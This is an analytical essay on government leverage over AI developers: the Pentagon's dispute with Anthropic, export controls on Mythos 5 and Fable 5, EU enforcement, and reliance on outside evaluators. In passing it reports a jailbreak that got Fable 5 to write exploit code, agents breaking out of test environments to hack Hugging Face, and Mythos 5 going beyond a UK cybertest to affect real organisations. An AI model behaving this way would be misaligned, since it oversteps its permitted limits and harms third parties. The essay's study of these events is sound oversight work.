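After the two interim decisions, Anthropic was barred from Pentagon contracts but could work for other agencies. Military contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it in other work, MeriTalk explained.

The government's reasons came from a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The evidence before the Northern District of California contradicted this. Once Anthropic hands a finished model to the department or a contractor, it cannot change the model, shut it down or see what users ask it. By the time of the ruling, the government had largely dropped the claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

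It argued instead that it could no longer trust Anthropic. Lin found that officials had lost their trust chiefly because the company criticised them in public, and that they had unlawfully retaliated against protected speech. Lin also held that Hegseth had no power to forbid contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic. In an earlier order, the Northern District of California (2026) pointed out that under this ban, a company that used Claude for a customer-service chatbot could not have been a defence contractor. But nobody disputed that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor.

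The D.C. Circuit appeals court reached the opposite result under the broader law. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. Anthropic trains restrictions into its models, and these had more than once stopped government users from doing something they wanted. A dispute over a military operation abroad had also left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

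Lin had found similar evidence much less persuasive. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had run into refusals in 2025 because it was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had helped fix this. In the dispute about the operation, an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use, but Amodei had assured the department that the company had no objection.

The majority accepted that Anthropic might have no "kill switch", but answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version and that the department cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Anthropic's good intentions made no difference, because the law covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. The judges also accepted that Hegseth could make a clean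 break instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. They thought he had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" after words such as "sabotage", and she took it to mean deceptive, subversive acts rather than a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from the technology trade association CCIA, argues that the ruling could turn a law against foreign espionage into a way to coerce suppliers. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a narrower danger.

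The rulings differ less on the law than on the government's motives. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But Lin thought the government was punishing criticism, while the D.C. Circuit thought the government was rejecting a supplier's terms.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided whether to rehear it by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant the rehearing because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. A victory would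 let Anthropic compete for military work again, but the Pentagon had replaced Claude by October.

### The installed copy and the next version

Lin was describing the copy of Claude that the military already had, while the D.C. Circuit was concerned with the versions the military would want later. A developer can have a great deal of leverage over later versions even if it has none over the copy the military already has.

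Most customers send requests to computers that the developer or a cloud company controls, so the developer can cut them off the same day. In June, Anthropic withdrew two models from all its customers at once after the government's export order. The Pentagon was in a stronger position because it had an installed copy, much like a company that has downloaded an open-weight model.

Control over upgrades also gives a developer leverage, but that leverage builds slowly. Suppose the benefits department keeps a frozen copy of its model while newer models improve. Compared with having the latest version, it loses 0.1 in the first month, 0.2 in the second, and so on. The losses total 30 over two years, but only 2.8 over the first seven months. If the department can install a competitor's model in seven months, the developer can't keep it from leaving by controlling upgrades. That control matters much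 more when the customer has no other model to switch to.

The government also worried that Anthropic might secretly train its own moral or political judgements into a future version. The department and its cloud providers test every new version before they approve it, and Lin noted that the government had not explained why those tests would miss such a change. Tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances, but that is true of every developer's models, so replacing Anthropic with OpenAI doesn't remove the problem. Having several suppliers helps more, because the military can then reject one company's new version without falling behind.

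This worry about secret changes conflicted with Hegseth's threat. If Anthropic could alter its models whatever the contract said, accepting the contract would not have made it trustworthy. Lin took the argument as a concession that the company would have been punished even if it had agreed on February 27. A threat gives no reason to comply if the penalty follows either way. The government's lawyers probably overstated their case, since Michael was still negotiating on March 4.

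### Why dependence did not protect Anthropic

On one reading, dependence delayed Claude's removal but did not prevent it. The military took seven months to stop using Claude, while civilian agencies took days, and in the meantime it had to keep using a product that it called a danger to national security. This suggests that the earlier sections may exaggerate how well dependence protects a supplier, at least against a determined government.

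On another reading, Hegseth could carry out the threat only because Anthropic's competitors had models nearly as good. He cited the other vendors himself, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. If no other model had been good enough, the Pentagon would probably have extended the six-month transition period, as the Army kept extending Agility's contracts in Iraq and Afghanistan.

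The quarrel with SpaceX is a rough comparison, since there too the president threatened, in anger, to cut off a company that the Pentagon relied on. The government kept SpaceX's contracts after officials found that nobody else could do most of the work, but it dropped Claude, for which at least three other developers could offer a close substitute. This favours the second reading, but the cases differ in other ways. Musk quickly withdrew his own threat and the quarrel eased, whereas Anthropic held to its refusal and went to court.

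The government's anger makes the second reading harder to establish. There is no public study of what the military would lose without Claude, and Lin found that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic. They might have removed Claude even if its replacements had been much weaker. They also had an unusually strong reason to look tough, because they were about to rely on several other AI companies. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and risking the same designation. In the theory's terms, deterring future suppliers may have been a large part of B.

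The two readings are compatible. The removal took months because Claude was embedded in many systems and competitors needed security approvals. The Pentagon had something to move to at the end because the competitors' models were good enough. The delay is well documented. Without close competitors, the Pentagon would probably have backed down, given what happened with SpaceX and Agility, but one case can't prove it. By April, the same government was seeking access to Anthropic's new Mythos model while still removing Claude.

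Michael told reporters that depending on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. He worried that the chosen model might fall behind, since the leader in AI can change every month, rather than that a sole supplier could resist its customer. But keeping several models for that reason also makes it harder for any one developer to resist the department.

### Safety limits and the question of a veto

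Because the Pentagon could replace Claude, it could avoid Anthropic's safety limits. Anthropic kept its two prohibitions but lost the Pentagon as a customer. In January Hegseth had ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract, so a competitor that wanted the work had to accept terms that Anthropic had refused. OpenAI and the Pentagon reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", but Amodei dismissed it in a memo to staff as "safety theater". It is therefore unclear how much protection was lost when the Pentagon changed suppliers.

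A developer's safety conditions are weakest when its competitors will not insist on the same ones. If every capable developer had refused the same two uses, the Pentagon would have had to accept the limits, build its own model or force a developer to comply. This is Emerson's point about joining with others. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, but their employers were among the companies replacing it.

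The Pentagon replies that no vendor should hold a veto over military operations, however good its reasons. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in April that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* adds that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. Michael also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected the military to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to a limit, an arrangement few commanders would want to depend on.

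This argument has force, and it applies beyond AI. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. An irreplaceable developer could impose selfish or reckless conditions as easily as careful ones, and the military would be no more able to refuse them.

But Anthropic's conduct did not look much like hold-up. The contract had included the two limits from the start, and the Pentagon was the side that asked for new terms. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and offered to help the department leave. A supplier that states its limits openly and lets the customer go declines to take part in certain uses without preventing them. The Pentagon could have ended the contract, which Lin would have allowed, without trying to ban every military contractor from doing business with Anthropic.

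Amodei objected to mass surveillance partly because the law had not caught up with the technology. If Congress outlawed such surveillance, "all lawful uses" would exclude it whichever company supplied the model, and the limit would no longer depend on how hard that company was to replace.

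## Mythos and Fable: government action against a model without an equal

The Pentagon was slow to remove Claude mainly because the military had built it into so many classified systems. Twice in 2026, though, the US government had to decide what to do about Anthropic models that were only days old. Nobody had had time to build much around these models, so any protection they had came from their capabilities. In April, officials wanted a new Anthropic model even though the Pentagon was excluding the company, and in June they cut off that model's successors.

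### A new model from an excluded company

On April 7 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave about 40 selected organisations a model called Mythos Preview to find and repair security flaws in their own software. Anthropic named only 12 of the organisations. It considered the model too good at breaking into computers for general release.

A day later, a court decision left Anthropic barred from Pentagon contracts. Within about two weeks, Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), a Pentagon intelligence agency, was using Mythos Preview anyway. The White House was also negotiating access for other agencies, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*. Court documents confirm only part of this account.

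| Reported event | Basis |
|---|---|
| Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos, then gave access to government partners | An Anthropic declaration, undisputed in court |
| Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on April 17 | The same declaration |
| The White House budget office began preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos | News reports that the court cited |
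| The NSA used Mythos | Two unnamed sources, and news reports that the court cited |
| Other parts of the Pentagon used it too | One unnamed source |
| CISA, which helps defend civilian infrastructure, had no access | Two unnamed sources |

The Northern District of California noted that the government had submitted no evidence to explain why it would work on such projects with a company it considered an intolerable risk. Emil Michael, who had written the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, gave a partial explanation on television. Stocktwits' *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic's Mythos A 'National Security Moment'* quotes him as saying that the blacklisting stood but Mythos was a separate matter, because its capabilities were "particular to finding cyber vulnerabilities and patching them". He also said that any use was for analysis and that the department would not put Mythos into its systems,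 according to ThreatCluster's *Pentagon CTO Confirms Anthropic's Mythos Remains a Supply Chain Risk*. If the NSA used Mythos to search its own networks for flaws, as other recipients did, it would be hard to distinguish analysis from use.

The arrangement resembles the exceptions the Army made for Agility, an excluded supplier it could not replace in time. The Pentagon was moving its ordinary work from Claude to competing models, yet one of its agencies reportedly used the Anthropic product that had no obvious substitute. One official told Axios that the Department of Energy, for example, was worried about Chinese attacks on the power grid, "so you want Anthropic". During the February dispute, a defence official had said the talks continued only because "these guys are that good".

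But officials could have wanted Mythos without meaning to rely on it. A government has good reason to examine any model that might help someone attack its networks, and another official told Axios that the government had to evaluate every model to see where the frontier was. The NSA may not have needed a formal exception, because the ban restricted contracts and Anthropic was doing some of its security work for national-security customers for free. The departments also had different interests. Energy and the Treasury had no stake in the argument over autonomous weapons, and by April the courts allowed them to deal with Anthropic.

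So "exception" is a looser description here than it was for Agility. Still, if another model could have found the same flaws, agencies could have used it and stayed out of an awkward dispute with the Pentagon. They pursued Mythos instead, which suggests they thought no other model could do the job, though no public comparison from April shows whether they were right.

Mythos got government officials to listen to Anthropic, but it did not end the ban. The official who spoke of evaluating every model complained that the company was using a "cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government", and was succeeding. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) recounts that in May the government's lawyers were still defending the designation while other officials worked out how to adopt Mythos. The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation in early June, according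 to Miller's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (2026), and won in the D.C. Circuit in September. An overseer can make an exception for one product much more easily than it can drop a whole penalty, so it may exempt only the unique model and keep punishing the rest of the developer's business.

Anthropic also decided who got the model. CISA had to advise banks and power companies about AI-powered attacks without access to the tool that worried them most. Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* could not establish why, but noted that the agency had lost more than a third of its staff, which may have made it slow to ask. There is no sign that Anthropic used access to reward or punish anyone. A less scrupulous developer could do so, because an agency denied access would have to rely on the older models that other agencies have been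 using since last year.

### The order of June 12

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a stronger model. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5, the version for everyone else, had extra safeguards that blocked most cybersecurity requests. Anthropic described Fable 5 as more capable than any model it had previously made generally available, and the best on nearly every benchmark it had tested.

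Amazon's researchers soon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive called the Treasury secretary about the jailbreak, according to a Wall Street Journal account in SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). David Sacks wrote that the White House had asked Amodei to fix or withdraw Fable 5, and that Amodei had declined.

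The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It was an "is-informed" letter, which notifies one company that it needs a licence for exports that might otherwise require none. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation meant to keep goods from foreign military intelligence services. The licence requirement covered every foreign national, including those in the United States and those working for Anthropic.

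Both steps were new. The department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and three of its published opinions had led companies to believe that using software remotely was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada quickly sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

The order took effect immediately. Because Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationalities, it disabled both models for everyone that day. Customers got no notice, though they usually get at least two months before Anthropic retires a model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the letter did not specify the danger and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally.

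The order formally restricted one group of users, but in practice it amounted to a complete withdrawal. The Commerce Department either did not foresee this effect or accepted it. An overseer can limit a restriction to one group only if the developer can tell who belongs to it. If the developer can't, a moderate penalty becomes a severe one, and an overseer that foresees this has more reason to hesitate.

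Finding a workable dividing line took two weeks. On June 26 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent a second letter that exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls on Mythos 5. Anthropic said the partners were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable until July 1.

### What users lost, and where they went

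No public figures show where Fable 5's users went during the 18 days of the controls. Most probably stayed with Anthropic, since its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, were still available. Switching a simple application to one of them may have meant editing one model name. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* told companies to search their software for calls to the suspended models and reroute them. The law firm added that some would first have to check their contracts and data rules, and whether they had validated the substitute. A careful hospital or bank might not have finished those checks before Fable 5 came back.

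Some reports seem to overstate the harm. Tom Tugendhat, a British member of parliament, said that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight in the middle of vital research. But Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so they could presumably go back to whatever they had used the week before. The organisations using Mythos 5 to defend their networks probably lost more, since Anthropic says no other model is as good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The order's wording also covered the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body whose staff had been testing Fable 5's safeguards, so it may have interrupted the kind of testing that the American government wanted.

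The benefits department in the earlier example shows how much the model's age matters. Suppose the department had moved its claims work to a new model only three days before and had kept the old system running. It could go back with no one-off cost or transition, losing only the improvement, worth perhaps 1 a month, or 24 over two years. That is well below the 60 it stands to gain, so a threat to drop the new model would be credible. Carrying out the same threat against a model it had used for a year would cost the department 107.

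This makes the June order a weak test of whether a government is willing to switch off a model that people depend on. It is better evidence that acting early causes little disruption. A regulator that finds a fault in a model's first week can return everyone to the previous week's arrangements, but after six months it has to consider all the software, data and habits that users have built around the model.

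Fable 5's lead did not last long either. On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it was giving its next models to a small group of partners first. It released them widely in July. By mid-July, *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (Willison, 2026) argued that Anthropic could no longer reasonably remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions, because one of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was competing with it. Even if the government had kept the order in place all summer, users would have had something close to Fable 5 within weeks.

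### Why the government lifted the order

The Commerce Department removed the controls on June 30. In return, Anthropic agreed to tell the government about any malicious use it found, to search for security risks and deal with them, and to help write standards for later models, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026). In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also commits to giving government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and to providing staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continues work that the company and the government had done together for nearly two years.

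The company also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks forbidden requests. It stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passes the blocked request to Opus 4.8. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested both the old and new safeguards.

The simplest explanation is that the government lifted the order because Anthropic had fixed the fault. If Sacks is right, Amodei refused to repair or withdraw Fable 5 before the order. Afterwards, Anthropic repaired it within three weeks, and the government let it back on the market. In his June 26 letter, Lutnick had already cited "significant progress" in the talks. The repair also had drawbacks that a purely cosmetic change would not have had. Anthropic admits that the classifier interrupts more harmless coding work, and *Fable's Return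 and Fallout* reports user complaints that the model was worse than before.

Anthropic's own evidence makes the repair look less important. In its tests, several weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model it tried, including Haiku 4.5, a small and older Claude model, could reproduce the one piece of attack code. Anthropic says CAISI agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the order removed little danger, and officials may have lifted it because they came to see it as a mistake. Anthropic had called it a misunderstanding from the start.

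However, Anthropic had good reason to play down the fault, and British testers were less reassuring. Xander Davies of the AI Security Institute wrote that his team had got malicious answers out of Fable 5 within hours, and that two more days of work had sometimes extended this to several steps of an attack. Anthropic replied that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Davies had claimed only substantial progress towards one, so the statements are compatible, but they give different impressions of how well the safeguards worked.

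The order in which the models returned is the main evidence that dependence led the government to relent. The government cleared Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, four days before Fable 5, and the organisations that defend American infrastructure were the first to get Mythos 5 back. This order is consistent with officials wanting the tool back, but also with a concern about jailbreaks. Trusted partners already had permission to use Mythos 5's hacking skills and had no need to trick it, whereas anybody could try to trick Fable 5.

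The government also faced other kinds of pressure. A lawsuit threatened to test its new reading of export law. A European Commission spokesman said that such measures should not discriminate against partners, and two French politicians called the order a wake-up call and urged Europeans to back their own AI companies. This pressure came from other people's dependence on the model, and an overseer may feel it even when the overseer could manage without the model.

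The repair seems the best explanation of the timing, though dependence may be one reason Mythos 5 returned early. A government that could not do without these models would probably not have cut them off without notice on a Friday evening. Its dependence was not growing either, since OpenAI's next models were about to arrive. But officials have not published their reasoning, and the quick repair left the more important question of how much the government depended on the model untested. If the fault had taken six months to fix, the government would have had to choose between accepting the danger and going without the model, and its choice would have shown how dependent it was.

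The order also differed from a threat to exclude a supplier permanently. Once such a threat has failed to deter, carrying it out serves no purpose. A suspension that ends when the developer fixes the fault still serves one, because every further day gives the developer another reason to comply. It also costs less than permanent exclusion. In the example, a suspension costs the benefits department 10 a month, so if the developer gives in after two weeks, the department has spent 5 to gain about 60. The developer can try to wait it out, since after six months the department would have spent as much as it could hope to gain.

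Anthropic was badly placed to wait. It had filed for its stock-market listing only days earlier, and SiliconANGLE predicted that the ban would deter investors and delay the sale. A long suspension of its best product would have been hard to explain to buyers of its shares. The company did go public in November, in what the Associated Press called the biggest such offering ever, but its managers could not have known in June that it would.

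### Useful and dangerous for the same reason

Bargaining theory, in its simplest form, predicts that a government will be reluctant to act against a model without an equal. The American government roughly fit that prediction in April but not in June. Part of the difference comes from the burden each action would have imposed. To use Mythos Preview, officials only had to tolerate an inconsistency, and the June order mostly burdened people outside the government.

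How much protection a developer gets from having a unique model also depends on what the model can do. A model that finds software flaws better than any other is valuable to defenders, which raises K, the loss from no longer having it. The same skill could do great damage if misused, which raises B, the benefit of stopping the model. Because B and K rise together, being unique may give the developer no extra protection. A unique model for scheduling operations or reading benefit claims would be different, because doing those things well does not make it more dangerous.

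Fable 5 and Mythos 5 partly separated danger from usefulness. By Anthropic's account, Fable 5 had no unique offensive capability because its safeguards blocked it, yet it remained the best available model for much ordinary work. If safeguards like these hold, they lower B and leave K nearly as high, so a regulator has less reason to act and is also less willing to. That is a good outcome if the safeguards work. If they work less well than everyone believes, the regulator will have underestimated the danger of a product that is disruptive to withdraw.

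### The European Commission's turn

The next test may come in Europe, where the Commission gained the power on August 2 to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales and can restrict or recall a model. It is looking at the incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic and hacked other organisations, including Hugging Face.

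Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that by July 31 the Commission was already talking to both companies. The Commission later asked more than 30 AI companies how they handle safety, security and training, which MLex called its first regulatory move under the law. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, writes in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that OpenAI and Anthropic had each handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office found them insufficient and made formal requests. Formal proceedings could begin in December or slip to January, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. On December 6, Stanciuc (2026) quoted a spokesperson in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* saying the Commission was still assessing the replies.

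The Commission has also sought to use Mythos itself. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that in late May its officials planned to visit San Francisco to ask for access. On June 1 the Commission confirmed to Reuters that talks were going well (*EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic*, 2026), and Anthropic was reportedly about to admit the EU's cybersecurity agency to Glasswing. Eleven days later the American order barred all foreigners from Mythos 5. European officials may therefore worry about losing such tools through Washington's decisions as well as their own.

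European regulators can still fine Anthropic without giving anything up. A fine of three per cent of annual sales would be about eleven days' revenue, or roughly $2 billion at Anthropic's third-quarter rate. A company of that size would be more likely to pay the fine or fight it in court than to leave the European market.

Restricting the models would be much harder than it was for Washington in June. European companies have had months to build software around them, and the older versions might not be spared again. The Commission is also investigating two of the three companies that make the strongest public models. If it restricted only one company's models, customers could switch to the other's, but if it restricted both, most would have to switch to Google's or accept weaker ones. Taking the products off the market also would not directly fix the problem, which is how the companies run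 their tests. It would mainly deter future carelessness, and a large fine could do that with far less disruption.

If the Commission only imposes a fine, it will be difficult to tell whether it held back because of dependence or because a fine was proportionate. It might also impose no penalty, for purely legal reasons. The AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers these tests, although people familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. The Commission's response would reveal more if it found a serious continuing danger in a widely used model and the developer refused to fix it.

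## When one evaluator is trusted by everyone

The European Commission has had trouble getting adequate documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. This problem is common among overseers, who can't see inside a laboratory themselves, so they rely on evaluators. If they all rely on the same one, that evaluator becomes hard to replace too.

### Dependence in both directions

Suppose a law forbids releasing a frontier model without an outside review, and the regulator trusts only one evaluator to write it. The evaluator becomes careless, so the regulator threatens to stop accepting its reviews. To use invented figures, recruiting and vetting a new team would cost $5 million. Releases would stop for nine months at $8 million a month, or $72 million. Over the remaining 15 months of a two-year period, the new team's weaker work would cost $1 million a month, bringing the total to $92 million. If ending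 the carelessness is worth $40 million, the regulator would lose by carrying out its threat.

If a second evaluator could immediately take on half the reviews, the monthly loss would fall to 4 and the total to 56, which is still too much. But if other evaluators could take over all the reviews within a month, the total would be 36, and the threat would be credible. The regulator therefore needs evaluators with spare capacity, because fully booked ones would not help it much, however many there were.

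The developer also depends on the evaluator. Where the law requires a review, the developer can't release a model that the evaluator refuses to vouch for. Even without such a law, the developer has to explain the refusal to its customers and investors.

The evaluator, in turn, needs access to the model, and usually also to the developer's records and staff. The developer can threaten to withhold that access. Even an honest evaluator might give in and soften a criticism because it believes that keeping its access will let it catch something worse next year.

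Being the only trusted evaluator gives some protection against this threat, because a developer that expels it will look as if it has something to hide. If there are six respected evaluators, the developer can quietly drop a strict one. Approving more evaluators therefore strengthens the regulator's threat, but it also strengthens the developer's if the developer chooses its evaluator.

### Who can evaluate a frontier model

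In late 2026 nearly all outside evaluators worked by consent.

| Evaluator | What it is | Access | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit funded by donations | Six staff inside Anthropic, and a pilot at OpenAI | Consent |
| Apollo Research | Research organisation with a monitoring product | Six staff inside OpenAI for four months | Consent |
| Transluce | Nonprofit | Staff inside OpenAI for six weeks | Consent |
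| Goodfire | Company funded by investors | A pilot at OpenAI | Consent |
| SecureBio | Nonprofit | Works with Anthropic | Consent |
| Accenture | Consulting firm | Works with Anthropic | Consent |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government body | Tests models, sometimes with safeguards off | Consent |
| CAISI | Part of the US Commerce Department | Early access to important Anthropic models | Consent, promised as the June export controls ended |
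| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission | Can demand access, including to source code | Law |

The AI Office's powers come from Article 92 of the AI Act, which also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to test a model on its behalf. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses. No other evaluator in the table has a comparable right.

Public pledges can still put pressure on a company to consent to evaluation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites the company's September promise of stronger outside assessment and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A company that breaks such a pledge will be embarrassed, but the pledge doesn't give any particular evaluator a right of access.

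Evaluators want to work inside the companies because testing a finished model reveals too little. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the break-in at Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so testing the finished model could not have caught it. Some risks also depend on how a company supervises its models internally, and a model may behave differently if it detects a test.

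It is harder to make an evaluator independent than to give it access. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR has traditionally turned down developers' money for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models. Accenture sells services built on Claude, so it has more reason than METR to stay on good terms with Anthropic, even if that business is a small part of its revenue. Goodfire, which is evaluating OpenAI, took an investment from Anthropic in 2025.

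A government evaluator doesn't have these commercial ties, but it can make mistakes. The UK institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with the model's cyber safeguards disabled. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did at the time. It reported the incident itself and has since changed the practice. Dropping an evaluator for a fault it disclosed and corrected would be hard to justify, but even with a good reason to drop the institute, very few other bodies could have taken over its work.

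### What METR could publish

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how an evaluator can criticise a developer that controls its access. Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on the danger of AI automating research. METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show this. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to change the public report in response.

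Anthropic's August report argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developer did not intend, was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

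Jurkovic and colleagues had read the internal version of the report. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who had only the public version would therefore have judged the monitoring too favourably and needed METR to correct that judgment.

Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it, and did neither. METR made small changes in response to Anthropic's comments but kept all its conclusions. On October 15, five days before the review appeared, Anthropic announced that METR staff would get access similar to an employee's. METR had evidently kept its place despite its earlier criticism. But the public can see only the criticisms that METR published, so it can't tell whether METR held anything back to protect its access.

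Under the new terms, Anthropic can no longer veto what METR publishes, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). This is an important improvement for METR, but Anthropic can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*.

Anthropic soon used that right heavily. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published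 a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

METR could also publish an unwelcome conclusion. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Redactions make an evaluator harder to replace, because readers who can't see the evidence have to trust whoever did. If METR published everything, any competent researcher could check its reasoning, and a regulator that lost confidence in METR could ask someone else to review the same material. Cotra (2026) argues more broadly for publication in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and Cotra thinks they can't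 develop safety standards while they have to rely on opaque judgements. But Anthropic has a serious reason for secrecy, since details that speed up a competitor's research could increase the danger METR was assessing.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the arrangement may make oversight worse by looking like a check when it isn't one. METR has few staff, and it has disclosed that some have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It also works from a research centre that hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges points out that financial auditors with such ties might have to withdraw, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR's reviews weaken the suggestion that it is too friendly to criticise Anthropic, but Anthropic could still end the arrangement. Only a legal right of access would fully remove that objection.

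### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on a company's employees, who know where the problems are. In the summer of 2026, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) write that the testers had access to the company's code and internal documents and interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. Their full 61-page report went only to OpenAI staff.

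By the start of October, OpenAI had parted ways with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who it said had mishandled sensitive information. The two sides disagree about the reason, and contact with METR is part of the dispute.

OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say which information they had mishandled.

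Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests.

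Both accounts could be partly true, because someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share more than the rules allow. Outsiders can't tell without knowing what the researchers shared. The effect on other employees may be the same whoever was right. The three said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. An employee who doesn't know which conversations with METR are permitted has good reason to keep them short.

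In November OpenAI made formal agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest, publication and discussions with employees. Clear written rules could make it safer for employees to speak openly, if the company follows them.

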